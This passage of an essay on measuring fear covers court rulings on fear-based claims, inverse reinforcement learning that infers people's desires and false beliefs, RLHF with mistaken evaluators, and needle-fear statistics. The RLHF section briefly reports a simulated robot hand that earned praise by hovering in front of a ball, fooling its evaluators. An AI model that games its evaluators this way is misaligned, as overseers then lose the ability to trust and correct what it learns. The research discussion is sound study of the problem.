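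The Washington Supreme Court reversed his decision and ordered an injunction against the sanitarium. Chadwick, who wrote the court's opinion in *Everett v. Paschall* (1910), relied on a state law under which an unlawful act could count as a nuisance if it disturbed other people's comfort or repose. He took comfort to include peace of mind, so he asked "not whether the fear is founded in science, but whether it exists". The English judge Lord Hardwicke had held that even reasonable fears don't create a nuisance, but Chadwick thought the Washington law had changed that rule.

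Chadwick limited which fears counted by judging comfort by the standards of people with ordinary tastes and sensibilities. He doubted that a court could call a fear unreasonable when the whole public shared it. But he pointed out that a careless nurse might relax the precautions, and that the trial judge had found that house flies could carry the germs. Because Chadwick wasn't fully convinced that the danger was imaginary, the case gives weaker support for counting baseless fears than his remark about science suggests.

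Chadwick also never weighed the neighbours' dread against the interests of the patients, although the trial judge had found the sanitarium a great benefit to the community. A measure of welfare would have to include both, which is especially important when people are afraid of other people. One of the decisions he relied on had kept a person with leprosy out of a residential neighbourhood, even though some medical experts thought the risk of contagion was remote.

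Later judges have cited *Everett v. Paschall* (1910) but have not always gone as far. In *Ferry v. City of Seattle*, the Washington court relied on it to treat a structure as a nuisance, but asked whether there was "a reasonable expectation that disaster may happen". This restored some of the emphasis on reasonableness that Chadwick had played down. An opinion in *Adkins v. Thomas Solvent Co.* quotes Chadwick on science and accepts that people today would call an injunction like his "anachronistic".

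Fear can also lower the price of land when the state takes part of it. New York's power authority acquired the right to run a high-voltage line across land in Delaware County that belonged to Joseph Criscuola and others. The owners said the rest of their land was worthless because the public feared cancer from the line, and they claimed compensation for the loss. The lower courts had denied compensation for such losses in a joint trial with 47 similar claims, because the owners hadn't proved that the fear was reasonable.

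In *Criscuola v. Power Authority* (1993), New York's highest court ruled that owners seeking compensation for lost market value did not have to prove that the public's fear of power lines was reasonable. Bellacosa, writing for the court, explained that market value can fall even if the fear is unreasonable. He quoted a Kansas court's reasoning that an owner who can find buyers only at half the old price has lost half the value. Whether power lines cause cancer was therefore irrelevant, and Bellacosa didn't want engineers and doctors to argue about it in a trial about prices.

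The owners still had to prove the loss. Bellacosa suggested comparing the prices of land with power lines to those of similar land without them. A "personal or quirky fear" would not be enough, and witnesses could not use their own fear as evidence that buyers were afraid. The court sent the case back for this proof. In a later case, *Jonas v. Power Authority*, the owners received $41,477 in direct damages but nothing for "cancerphobia", because they hadn't shown that power lines had lowered the value of land nearby.

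Other states had similar rules. Bellacosa cited a 1981 count in which 11 states accepted evidence of fear if the fear existed and affected prices, while four always rejected it. Lawyers nevertheless called the four states' rule the "majority" view. Florida, one of the four, later stopped requiring the fear to be reasonable. According to *Defending against EMF property devaluation cases*, an article in a trade journal, the New York decision soon began to change the outlook for electricity companies facing such claims.

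A fall in price is a poor measure of how bad a fear feels. Suppose a power line cuts a plot's value from $100,000 to $50,000. The owner loses $50,000 even if she has never worried about cancer. If buyers didn't mind the line, an owner who lay awake every night worrying about it would have no loss of value to claim.

The fall in price may not be a net loss. If a buyer who isn't afraid of the line would have paid $100,000 for the plot but gets it for $50,000, he gains what the seller loses. A calculation of total welfare would include both the gain and the loss, along with any fear people felt.

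### Reasonable fear without compensation

In 1984, Frank and Shirley Potter and their neighbours, Joe and Linda Plescia, found toxic chemicals in their wells near Salinas, California. Two of these, benzene and vinyl chloride, are known to cause cancer in humans. The chemicals came from a landfill where the tyre company Firestone had dumped toxic waste after promising not to. None of the four had cancer, but their long exposure had increased their risk, though experts at the trial said they couldn't quantify by how much. The trial judge awarded them a total of $800,000 for their lifelong fear of cancer.

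In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), Justice Baxter wrote for the California Supreme Court's majority that people do not need a physical injury to receive damages for fear. Requiring one would allow damages for fear that came with a trivial injury but deny them for serious and genuine fear without an injury.

Baxter accepted that someone with a 20 or 30 percent chance of cancer could fear it genuinely, seriously and reasonably. But the court decided that such a person should generally receive nothing for that fear in a negligence case. A claimant without a physical injury must show, through reliable medical or scientific opinion, that they will more likely than not develop the cancer.

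Suppose a company carelessly gives 1,000 people a 30 percent chance of cancer. About 300 will develop it, and all 1,000 may be reasonably terrified in the meantime. Under the court's rule, no one who is still healthy could recover damages for their fear.

Baxter's main concern was how many people might sue. Everyone is exposed to carcinogens, including natural ones in apples and coffee. He thought too many claims could make insurance unaffordable and discourage companies from developing new drugs. Payments for fear might also leave too little money for people who later developed cancer. A fixed threshold would also make decisions more consistent, since one jury might think a 2 percent risk was enough and another might not. These reasons for limiting compensation would apply even if everyone agreed that the fear was dreadful.

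The rule has an exception for companies that act with "oppression, fraud, or malice". Claimants against such companies needn't show that cancer is probable, only that their actual risk of it is significant and their fear is serious, genuine and reasonable. Baxter thought Firestone's conduct qualified, because a production manager had abandoned the company's own waste policy to save money. The court still set aside the $800,000 award and sent the case back.

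Malice may be a good reason to make a company pay more, but it doesn't show how frightened the victims are. The Potters could have been just as afraid of the water if Firestone had polluted it by accident.

Justice George, who disagreed with the probability requirement, compared the neighbours to a pedestrian whom a careless driver narrowly misses. The pedestrian can recover damages for serious distress. George saw no reason to give a company more protection because it had endangered more people. He also argued that "more likely than not" is a test for compensating someone for a future cancer, whereas the fear is an injury the person already has.

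George seems right that the fear has already made the person's life worse, even if the cancer never comes. But this doesn't resolve Baxter's worry about the cost of paying everyone. George also said that most other courts had not required the feared disease to be probable, and Baxter replied that many of those courts' cases involved people who already had serious physical injuries.

Under Baxter's rule, Happyville's residents would probably receive nothing even for their fear before the tests, because no reliable medical opinion had said they would probably get cancer.

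The court didn't decide what would happen to someone with a phobia. Baxter said the decision covered only fear of cancer, not cancerphobia, which he described as a mental illness in which a person repeatedly dreads cancer without any objective danger. Criscuola's claim used "cancerphobia" for a worry that was supposedly common among the public, so the word's appearance in a judgment doesn't prove that anybody had a phobia.

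Oganesyan (2017), in *Recovery of damages from the fear of cancer*, still presents the decision as setting the standard that California claimants have to meet. The California Supreme Court has also revisited another part of the decision, which allows people to recover the cost of medical check-ups after toxic exposure. The check-ups must be reasonable and the need for them reasonably certain, but cancer doesn't have to be probable.

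### Distress caused by a risk

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but many residents left their homes for several days. The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept it closed while considering whether it could operate safely. A group of residents, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that restarting it would cause severe psychological harm. They said local people were already suffering from anxiety and physical problems such as skin rashes and aggravated ulcers.

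The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982), the group wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to include psychological distress in its assessment, and wasn't asking for money. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the group because the Act gives psychological health the same recognition as other kinds of health. A dissenting judge objected that the agency would have to assess how people react to a risk as well as the risk itself.

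In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the justices unanimously reversed the appeals court. Everyone involved accepted that health could include psychological health. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, said that he didn't mean to belittle the residents' fears or suggest that the harm couldn't occur. His objection was that too many steps separated the harm from a change in the physical environment:

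restarting the reactor → risk of an accident → residents' perception of the risk → psychological harm

Rehnquist read the Act as covering only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a physical change. A risk isn't a physical change, because the accident may never happen. Justice Brennan agreed, but pointed out that the case didn't involve psychological harm from something people could directly sense. Distress at the noise of a new power station might therefore count under the Act, but distress at the thought of an explosion would not.

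Rehnquist also worried that agencies would need psychiatric expertise and would find it very hard to distinguish people harmed by fear of the reactor from people upset because they opposed the decision. He thought political disagreements belonged in the political process. The severity of the distress didn't matter, because even severe harm could be too remote from a physical change. Dougherty (1983) found no serious fault with the result but thought the opinion left some questions unresolved.

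The rule still held in a later case about a plan to kill deer. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects Psychological Harm Theory in Deer Culling Case*, the same appeals court that had sided with the Three Mile Island residents treated psychological harm to the public as too remote for the Act to cover.

Rehnquist's distinction may suit an environmental law, but it would be a bad rule for measuring welfare. Ruth's fear of the terrier also depends on a perception of risk. A system that ignored any distress caused partly by a perceived risk would ignore almost everything people with phobias suffer.

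The system would still need an estimate of how much distress an action causes. If the Commission had kept the second reactor closed, the residents would still have lived beside a damaged one, and some of their anxiety would probably have continued. Only the extra anxiety from the restart would count against restarting. The group said that even the possibility of reopening made people feel worse, so a fair comparison should also include how long the Commission took to decide.

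The danger at Three Mile Island wasn't wholly imaginary. The Commission had separately assessed the chance of another accident and concluded that it hadn't changed significantly since 1972, but the residents thought it was much higher. An agency could accept the Commission's estimate of the danger and still use the residents' estimate to predict how frightened they would be.

### Being worse off without being owed anything

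If Ruth sued the terrier's owner, she would almost certainly lose. Most people aren't afraid of a small, old dog on a lead, so Chadwick would probably say that her fear wasn't an ordinary one, and Bellacosa would call it personal. She couldn't show that the dog had lowered the value of her home or was likely to hurt her, and the owner hasn't done anything wrong. She still feels dreadful for a minute each time she meets the dog, and a system that learned about people's welfare from court awards would miss this.

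Courts have some reason to ask how many people share a fear, because a dog owner can't be expected to predict every unusual reaction. Ruth's neighbour may not know she is afraid. That is a reason not to blame the neighbour, but it doesn't show that Ruth suffers less.

The court in *Potter* restricted fear claims partly because very many people might be frightened, but in a welfare calculation each additional frightened person adds to the total harm. The original award averaged $200,000 each for four people, so the same payments to 1,000 people would cost $200 million. A government could reasonably decide against spending that much on compensation and still spend money on preventing or treating the fear.

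The evidence courts ask for can still be useful. Bellacosa's comparison of land with and without power lines could be adapted to people by comparing the sleep or anxiety of those who live near a line with that of those who don't. This would be better evidence of their distress than house prices are, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

Baxter also suggested a way to check whether people are exaggerating. All four neighbours had smoked for years, and cigarette smoke contains over 2,500 times the concentration of benzene found in their water. He said if someone had smoked heavily for 20 years without fearing cancer, a court could consider this when deciding whether their fear was genuine. But it would be weak evidence, because a smoker could be calm about a risk she had chosen and still be terrified of a smaller one that a company had secretly put in her water.

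The trial judge's list of damages in *Potter* is a better model. Besides the $800,000 for fear of cancer, he awarded $269,500 for psychiatric illness and its treatment, $142,975 for medical check-ups, and $108,100 for the disruption of the neighbours' lives, which included having to use bottled water and take showers elsewhere. A system for assessing phobias could likewise record the fear separately from the cost of treatment and the inconvenience of avoiding what the person fears. It would have to avoid counting the same suffering twice, which Firestone said the judge had done by paying for both fear and psychiatric illness.

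## Algorithms that infer desires and false beliefs from a walk to a restaurant

The system on Ruth's phone has little evidence except where she walks, whereas a court can ask frightened people to testify. Machine learning researchers have tried to infer both what a person wants and what she wrongly believes from her movements. One early example is a walk to lunch. Nobody in it is afraid, which makes it easier to see what the method can infer from behaviour and what it misses.

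Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, pointed out that people's mistakes are more regular than that. A man who smokes every day while wishing he could quit makes the same mistake thousands of times. An algorithm that treats mistakes as random will infer that he values smoking.

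### A model of someone choosing lunch

In an example from Evans and colleagues, a walker moves square by square around a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. An observer sees her route and tries to explain it.

The walker gets some utility, or benefit, from each restaurant. She also has beliefs about the map, such as a 90% probability that the Noodle Shop is open, and these can be wrong. If she sees something relevant, such as a dark window, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely she would be to see that if the possibility were true.

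She then chooses each step by a rule called softmax:

probability of an action ∝ e^(*α* × expected utility of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The expected utility depends on what she believes, not on what is true. If *α* is 0, she chooses at random. If it is very large, she always takes the option that looks best to her. In between, she usually chooses the better option, but makes more mistakes when the options have similar expected utilities.

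The model also allows for temptation. A reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures her impatience. With *k* = 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. After 30 days she will change her mind and take the $100. Evans and colleagues call a walker "Naive" if she doesn't foresee such changes of mind and "Sophisticated" if she does.

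Alice, who is Naive, sets off for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, but goes into a Donut Store on the way. She can't have wanted donuts all along, or she would have gone to the nearer branch. Beth, who is Sophisticated, has similar tastes but reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts.

To explain a route, the observer reasons backwards:

probability of an explanation, given the route ∝ probability of the route, given the explanation × prior probability of the explanation

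Each explanation combines the walker's tastes, her beliefs, her impatience, whether she foresees temptation and how random her choices are. Evans and colleagues started by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely, then had a computer work through the combinations. From Alice's route, it inferred that either her choices were very random or she was Naive. If she was Naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in to the donuts.

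Beth's longer route goes past the Noodle Shop. If the shop is closed, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

### Working out why Maya turned left

In a smaller example of this inference, Maya stands at a junction and turns left, toward the Noodle Shop, which is closed today. The Vegetarian Cafe, to the right, is open.

Suppose the cafe is worth 2 to her and *α* is 1. She either loves noodles, which makes a noodle lunch worth 4, or quite likes them, which makes it worth 1. She either thinks the shop is open or knows it is closed, and if she knows it is closed, turning left is worth 0. The observer first gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%.

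If Maya loves noodles and thinks the shop is open, the chance that she turns left is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88%. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Explanation | Chance that she turns left | Probability once she has |
|---|---|---|
| Loves noodles, thinks the shop is open | 88% | 63% |
| Quite likes noodles, thinks the shop is open | 27% | 19% |
| Loves noodles, knows the shop is closed | 12% | 9% |
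| Quite likes noodles, knows the shop is closed | 12% | 9% |

One turn at a junction has changed the observer's estimates to an 83% probability that Maya is mistaken about the shop and a 72% probability that she loves noodles.

A learner that assumes Maya knows the facts can use only the last two rows. Both rows give 12%, so it learns nothing about her taste in noodles and treats the turn as a mistake. If she makes the same turn every week, it will eventually infer that she chooses at random or enjoys walking down that street.

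Suppose the shop is open a week later, with its lights visible from the junction, and Maya turns left again. The probability that she loves noodles rises to 89%. The second walk is easier to interpret because the observer can be fairly sure what she believed.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues' walkers were invented, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against. They compared the model with people instead.

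In the first experiment, 120 people who knew the walker had accurate beliefs rated explanations of a route like Alice's or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, the walker might have false beliefs, and people wrote their own explanations, 31 for one route and 40 for the other. Most of these fit the model's categories, and people and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route. Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. One person wrote that the walker had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe.

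In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, even though a count of her choices would favor donuts, because she had reached the cafe by Beth's roundabout route, as if avoiding temptation. Of the human judges, 54% also thought she preferred the cafe.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Even the paper's margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin would be about 14 if each of the 50 people answered once. Agreement with people also doesn't show that an inference is right. If most people would misread Ruth's crossing, a model that agreed with them would be wrong too. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for further work.

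*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends this approach with a formula for inferring a person's goal together with the whole history of her beliefs. However, its model then assumes that she knows her surroundings perfectly, which rules out mistakes like Maya's.

Economists independently developed much the same mathematics. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that the softmax rule is the same formula as the multinomial logit model, which economists use to estimate preferences. They also describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. A phone that learns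 Ruth's preferences from her walks would do something similar on a smaller scale.

### Learning how someone thinks the controls work

Maya was wrong about a fact, but people can also be wrong about what their actions will do, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to infer such mistaken beliefs from people's behaviour.

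Reddy and colleagues' main test was a video game in which 12 people tried to land a spacecraft between two flags. Recordings of play show where the craft was and which thruster the player fired, but not where the player expected it to go. Because the researchers knew where each player was trying to land, they could look for the version of physics in which the player's actions would have made the most sense.

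Even a known goal isn't enough to infer a player's beliefs if it never changes. If she always aims for the same flags, her behaviour fits the absurd belief that every button takes her straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites, so that one set of imagined physics had to fit the attempts at all of them. In some experiments they also assumed that people's mistaken physics resembled the real physics.

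The program inferred that players imagined a game that ran more slowly than the real one. This made sense, because they often crashed and played as if they underestimated gravity. The program then worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the imagined game and chose the action that took it there in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

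But nobody could check the learned physics against what the players believed. The help also slowed the craft by 30% on average, and a slower craft might benefit someone who understood gravity perfectly but couldn't react in time.

The method depends on knowing what people want in the training tasks. Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle work without this knowledge, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. In a simulated test, a program that tried to learn a person's rewards and mistaken beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their method.

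In a game, the rules can specify where players should land, but in daily life an observer can rarely be sure of people's goals. Observers could be almost sure in the Amsterdam betting experiments, since the participants presumably wanted the money, but Ruth's phone has no data on what she wants from her walk to work.

In 2020, Gong and Zhang tried to relax these requirements by proposing a way to infer rewards and mistaken beliefs together from people's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans, Reddy and their colleagues also assume that a person's way of behaving stays fixed over time. If a player gets used to the thrusters, or Ruth gradually loses her fear, a model fitted to last year's behaviour will be out of date.

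### Choosing between clips

Developers of AI systems often ask people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to do more of what people prefer. The judges' false beliefs can also distort what the system learns.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She watches two clips. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, and in clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. She prefers A because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure.

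Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. She thinks A leaves the robot one step from the treasure, so she expects a further 10 − 1 = 9. If B leaves it three steps away, she expects a further 10 − 3 = 7.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | What she expects afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one step left | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| B, two steps right | −2 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose a learning algorithm is given the real map and built on the assumption that she knows it too. When she steps away from the treasure, the algorithm can explain her choice only by inferring that she values the left edge in itself. This inferred reward is wrong because it comes from her false belief about the map, and the robot may now head for the left edge even when she would hate it to.

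Marklund and Van Roy address this by learning the two middle columns separately. The learner fits a reward for each step and a second number for how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends. The second number then captures her mistake about the map, so the learner can still infer from the reward that she wants the treasure.

They prove that, under two assumptions, this separation recovers a reward function that matches what the person wants in the long run, even if her beliefs are wrong. The first is that some reward function can express her long-run preferences. The second is that she judges a clip by the future she imagines following it, and that the effects of where the robot starts eventually fade in that imagined future. The second assumption fits a robot that might fall off a cliff and break less well than one that wanders around a grid forever.

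In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider people who misunderstand what they have already seen. In an early experiment they describe, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their praise taught the robot to put its hand in the wrong place. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the praise as praise for grasping.

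In Lang and Forré's model, a person's rating depends on the features she thinks are present:

rating = sum over features of (how much of the feature she thinks is there) × (how much she values it)

Suppose a programmer rates two pieces of working code, each with a security flaw. She notices the flaw in the first piece and rates the code −3, but misses the flaw in the second and rates that code 5. An algorithm given only the code's features and her ratings would have very different ratings for the same features. If it were also given what she noticed, it would infer that she values working code at 5 and a security flaw at −8.

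If she had rated only the second piece, her rating would reveal nothing about how she feels about flaws. The learner could conclude that she likes them, and train a system to put them in. Lang and Forré give a general formula for what ratings leave undecided:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(*E*) ∩ *V*)

*V* contains all the ways she might value the features. *E* turns a set of values into ratings of what she thinks she saw, and ker(*E*) contains the sets of values for which all these ratings are zero. Adding one of these sets to her true values wouldn't change any of her ratings. Λ gives how much this would change the value of what really happened. If that change is always zero, her ratings are enough to recover how good each outcome is for her, even if she misunderstood some of what she saw.

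All this assumes that the developers know what the person believes, which Lang and Forré accept is unrealistic. They show that a more flexible model of her beliefs can sometimes replace the exact one, and suggest using large pre-trained AI models to build it, but they leave testing the idea to others.

People's ratings also depend on what they think a system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road beside a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and a car that drives poorly may go off the cliff if it learns from that preference.

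To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed some people a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that hadn't seen a video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

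Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to what people believed about the car. But someone who has just watched it crash might also find the faster clips frightening, even if she thinks this drive is safe. Her choice of the cautious clip would look the same, and the researchers didn't try to separate fear from belief.

### Why simplicity does not single out the right explanation

Each of these methods makes assumptions about how people choose. A designer might hope to avoid them by considering every possible explanation of someone's behaviour and picking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed in 2018 that this won't work. (This is the same Stuart Armstrong whose later agenda called a fear of flying "more tricky".)

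They divide an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which turns what the person wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly what she does. They also assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observations can't help.

The first part of the proof shows that any reward function, such as one on which Maya hates food, fits her behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces what she actually did. Her behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

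Most people would reject that planner as contrived, and the natural way to exclude it is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. By that measure, several absurd explanations of Maya's walk are very simple.

| What Maya wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She takes these steps whatever she wants |
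| To take exactly the steps she takes | She always does what she wants most |
| To avoid exactly the steps she takes | She always does what she wants least |

Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces Maya's behaviour, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to do this. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. Each of the three explanations in the table needs only that description and a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else", so all three are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be.

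Even if the designer somehow finds the right explanation, another one that is hardly any longer predicts the same behaviour. It reverses the reward function, so that Maya wants to avoid whatever she really wants, and changes the planner to reverse any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel out. A system therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to help Maya get noodles or keep her away from them.

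Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the right explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is. For instance, thinking of an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation of Maya is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic steps of their argument take little code. But no one could design the single-character language without already knowing the right explanation.

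A better reply is that useful systems don't need to consider every planner. Evans and colleagues consider only walkers who usually try to eat where they expect to enjoy the meal, which excludes a Maya who wants nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong don't object to such assumptions. They call them normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. The result therefore gives designers more reason to state their assumptions than to give up on inferring preferences.

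Asking Maya what she wants still requires assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. A system has to assume that she mostly means what she says, but that is much easier to accept than most assumptions about what a turn at a junction means.

### Learning biases, and getting them slightly wrong

Another response is to learn people's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) by training a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned. To get around the impossibility result, they either gave the network some tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues had, or started it close to rational planning and let it adjust. Mindermann and Armstrong called an early version of this work a promising first try.

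Learning people's biases could produce better estimates of what they wanted than assuming the wrong biases. But the network planned only approximately, which lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed mathematically that even very mild errors in the model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

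A cyclist's detour shows how this can happen. Suppose she rides ten minutes further to avoid a junction where she thinks she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, and the detour is only just worth it to her. A crash must then be as bad for her as losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week. But if the learner assumes that she knows the true chance, which is one in a million, it will infer that a crash is as bad as losing 10 million minutes, or about 19 years. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in her estimate of the risk makes the inferred loss a thousand times too large. A route planner that used this inferred loss would send her on very long detours to avoid tiny risks.

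Skalse and Abate warn about how bad the errors can get, not how bad they usually are. If the designer knows roughly how much people dislike crashes, a figure of 19 years will look suspicious, and the learner can allow for a false belief instead. The designer has no such check for a desire that varies greatly from person to person.

### How the walk feels

When Maya finds the Noodle Shop closed, she is hungry and probably disappointed. In the numbers above, reaching the closed shop is worth 0, and her disappointment isn't included. Her false belief matters in the model only because it made her turn left. If a system told her at the junction that the shop was closed, she would go to the cafe, and her mistake would do her almost no harm.

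This mistake does little harm when it is about lunch, but it matters for Ruth. Reddy and colleagues' method helps a person pursue her goal in the world as it is, rather than as she imagines it. If a system using it inferred that Ruth's goal was to get to work without being bitten, it would wrongly send her past the terrier and ignore her fear.

Marklund and Van Roy's method could lose the fear in a similar way. If Ruth watched a clip that ended just before someone reached the dog, her dread of the next few seconds would affect only the number for what she expected to happen after the clip, which also includes the effect of her mistaken beliefs. A system that kept the reward and recalculated that number from the facts would discard her dread along with the imaginary bite, unless it had learned elsewhere that being afraid is bad for her.

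Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models, choices look random partly because the person responds to influences on each option that an observer can't see. But the standard version assumes that these influences average out to zero in every situation. Ruth's fear doesn't average out, because it counts against the same pavement every time the terrier is on it. The model would therefore treat it as a stable dislike of being near dogs.

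Evans and colleagues' method allows a better model, like the one that gave the Skywalk visitor's fear its own term. The method's reward function depends on a person's state, and a designer could include in that state how frightened she is as well as where she is standing. But the algorithm would then have one more thing to infer from the same walk.

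## One refused blood test with three explanations

Ruth loses a minute when she crosses the road to avoid a dog. People who are afraid of needles can lose much more, because they may refuse a vaccine or a blood test that would have caught a disease early. A doctor, or an AI system advising the doctor, then has to work out why they refused.

### How often needle fear leads to missed care

McLenon and Rogers reviewed 119 studies in *The Fear of Needles*. Most children were afraid of needles, as were 20–50% of adolescents, roughly 20–30% of adults between 20 and 40, and fewer than 5% of the oldest people. Most of this fear falls short of a phobia. In the World Mental Health Surveys, 3.0% of people had a phobia of blood, injections or injury.

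Even so, the fear keeps many people from getting vaccinated. In the studies that McLenon and Rogers reviewed, 16% of adult patients avoided flu vaccination because of it. Healthcare workers presumably know that injections rarely injure anyone, but 8% of those in hospitals and 18% of those in long-term care avoided the vaccine for the same reason.

These figures depend on the reasons people gave, and some of those people might have skipped the vaccine anyway. At an Australian general practice, 64.1% of patients with needle fear said they would avoid a future flu vaccination, but so did 19.5% of patients without the fear.

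*Injection fears and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* reports a survey of 15,014 British adults in early 2021. Of those who screened positive for a phobia of blood, injections or injury, 22.0% were hesitant about the vaccine, compared with 11.5% of the rest. The researchers estimated that about one in nine cases of hesitancy might disappear if nobody had the phobia. But 26.2% of the sample screened positive, many times the rate in the World Mental Health Surveys, so the questionnaire probably also counted many people with ordinary fear.

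People also avoid blood tests. *Examining associations between medical fear and perceptions of provider trust, provider empathy* cites an international study in which 52% of participants reported avoiding blood draws. In its own sample of young adults at college, 33% of those with medical fears had delayed or avoided care. In *Prevalence, factors associated and management of needle phobia among the general population*, a survey in Saudi Arabia and Egypt, 22.2% of participants had avoided a treatment because it involved a needle.

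Nobody knows how many people refuse needles out of fear. *The Role of Needle Fear in Pediatric Flu Vaccine Hesitancy* points out that people who avoid vaccination because of a needle phobia are hard to count, since they also avoid the medical system. In *Factors associated with documented distress during venipuncture in routine health checkups*, Yuan, Yen and colleagues (2026) used records from a Taiwanese hospital and found that nurses had noted distress in only 162 of 15,932 adults who gave blood at a check-up, or about 1%. But the researchers had excluded 1,711 people who had no blood drawn. If one in ten of those had refused out of fear, including them would more than double the number of frightened people.

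### A danger that fear can cause

People with a phobia of blood or injections often faint, so the danger isn't wholly imaginary. Most phobias make the heart race. *Blood Injury and Injection Phobia* explains that in this one, the heart typically speeds up and then slows down, and blood pressure falls.

According to *The incidence of vasovagal reactions during earlobe piercing*, 56% of people with needle phobia have lost consciousness during an injection or blood draw. That seems to be a lifetime figure, so the risk at any one test is lower. Among blood donors, few of whom are likely to be phobic, 2–3% of adults and 8% of older teenagers faint. Most people who faint are unharmed, but some fall and suffer cuts, concussion or broken bones.

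A patient who says she might pass out and hit her head may have good reason to think so. *The Impact of Relational and Organizational–Environmental Aspects in Hospital Blood Collection* notes that a patient who faints without proper help can fall unconscious, possibly with serious consequences. A nurse who knew about the risk could have the patient lie down before the test.

### Amy, Ben and Cara

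In this invented example, a doctor offers the same routine blood test to Amy, Ben and Cara, and all three refuse. The example leaves out fainting at first.

Suppose the test is worth 10 units of benefit to each of them, and the injury that some of them fear would cost 100. Let *q* be the chance of injury that a person believes in, and *D* the distress of having the test. The person refuses if

*q* × 100 + *D* > 10

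| | Believed chance of injury (*q*) | Expected loss from injury | Distress (*D*) | What the person expects the test to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 20% | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Ben | 0% | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| Cara | 10% | 10 | 10 | −10 |

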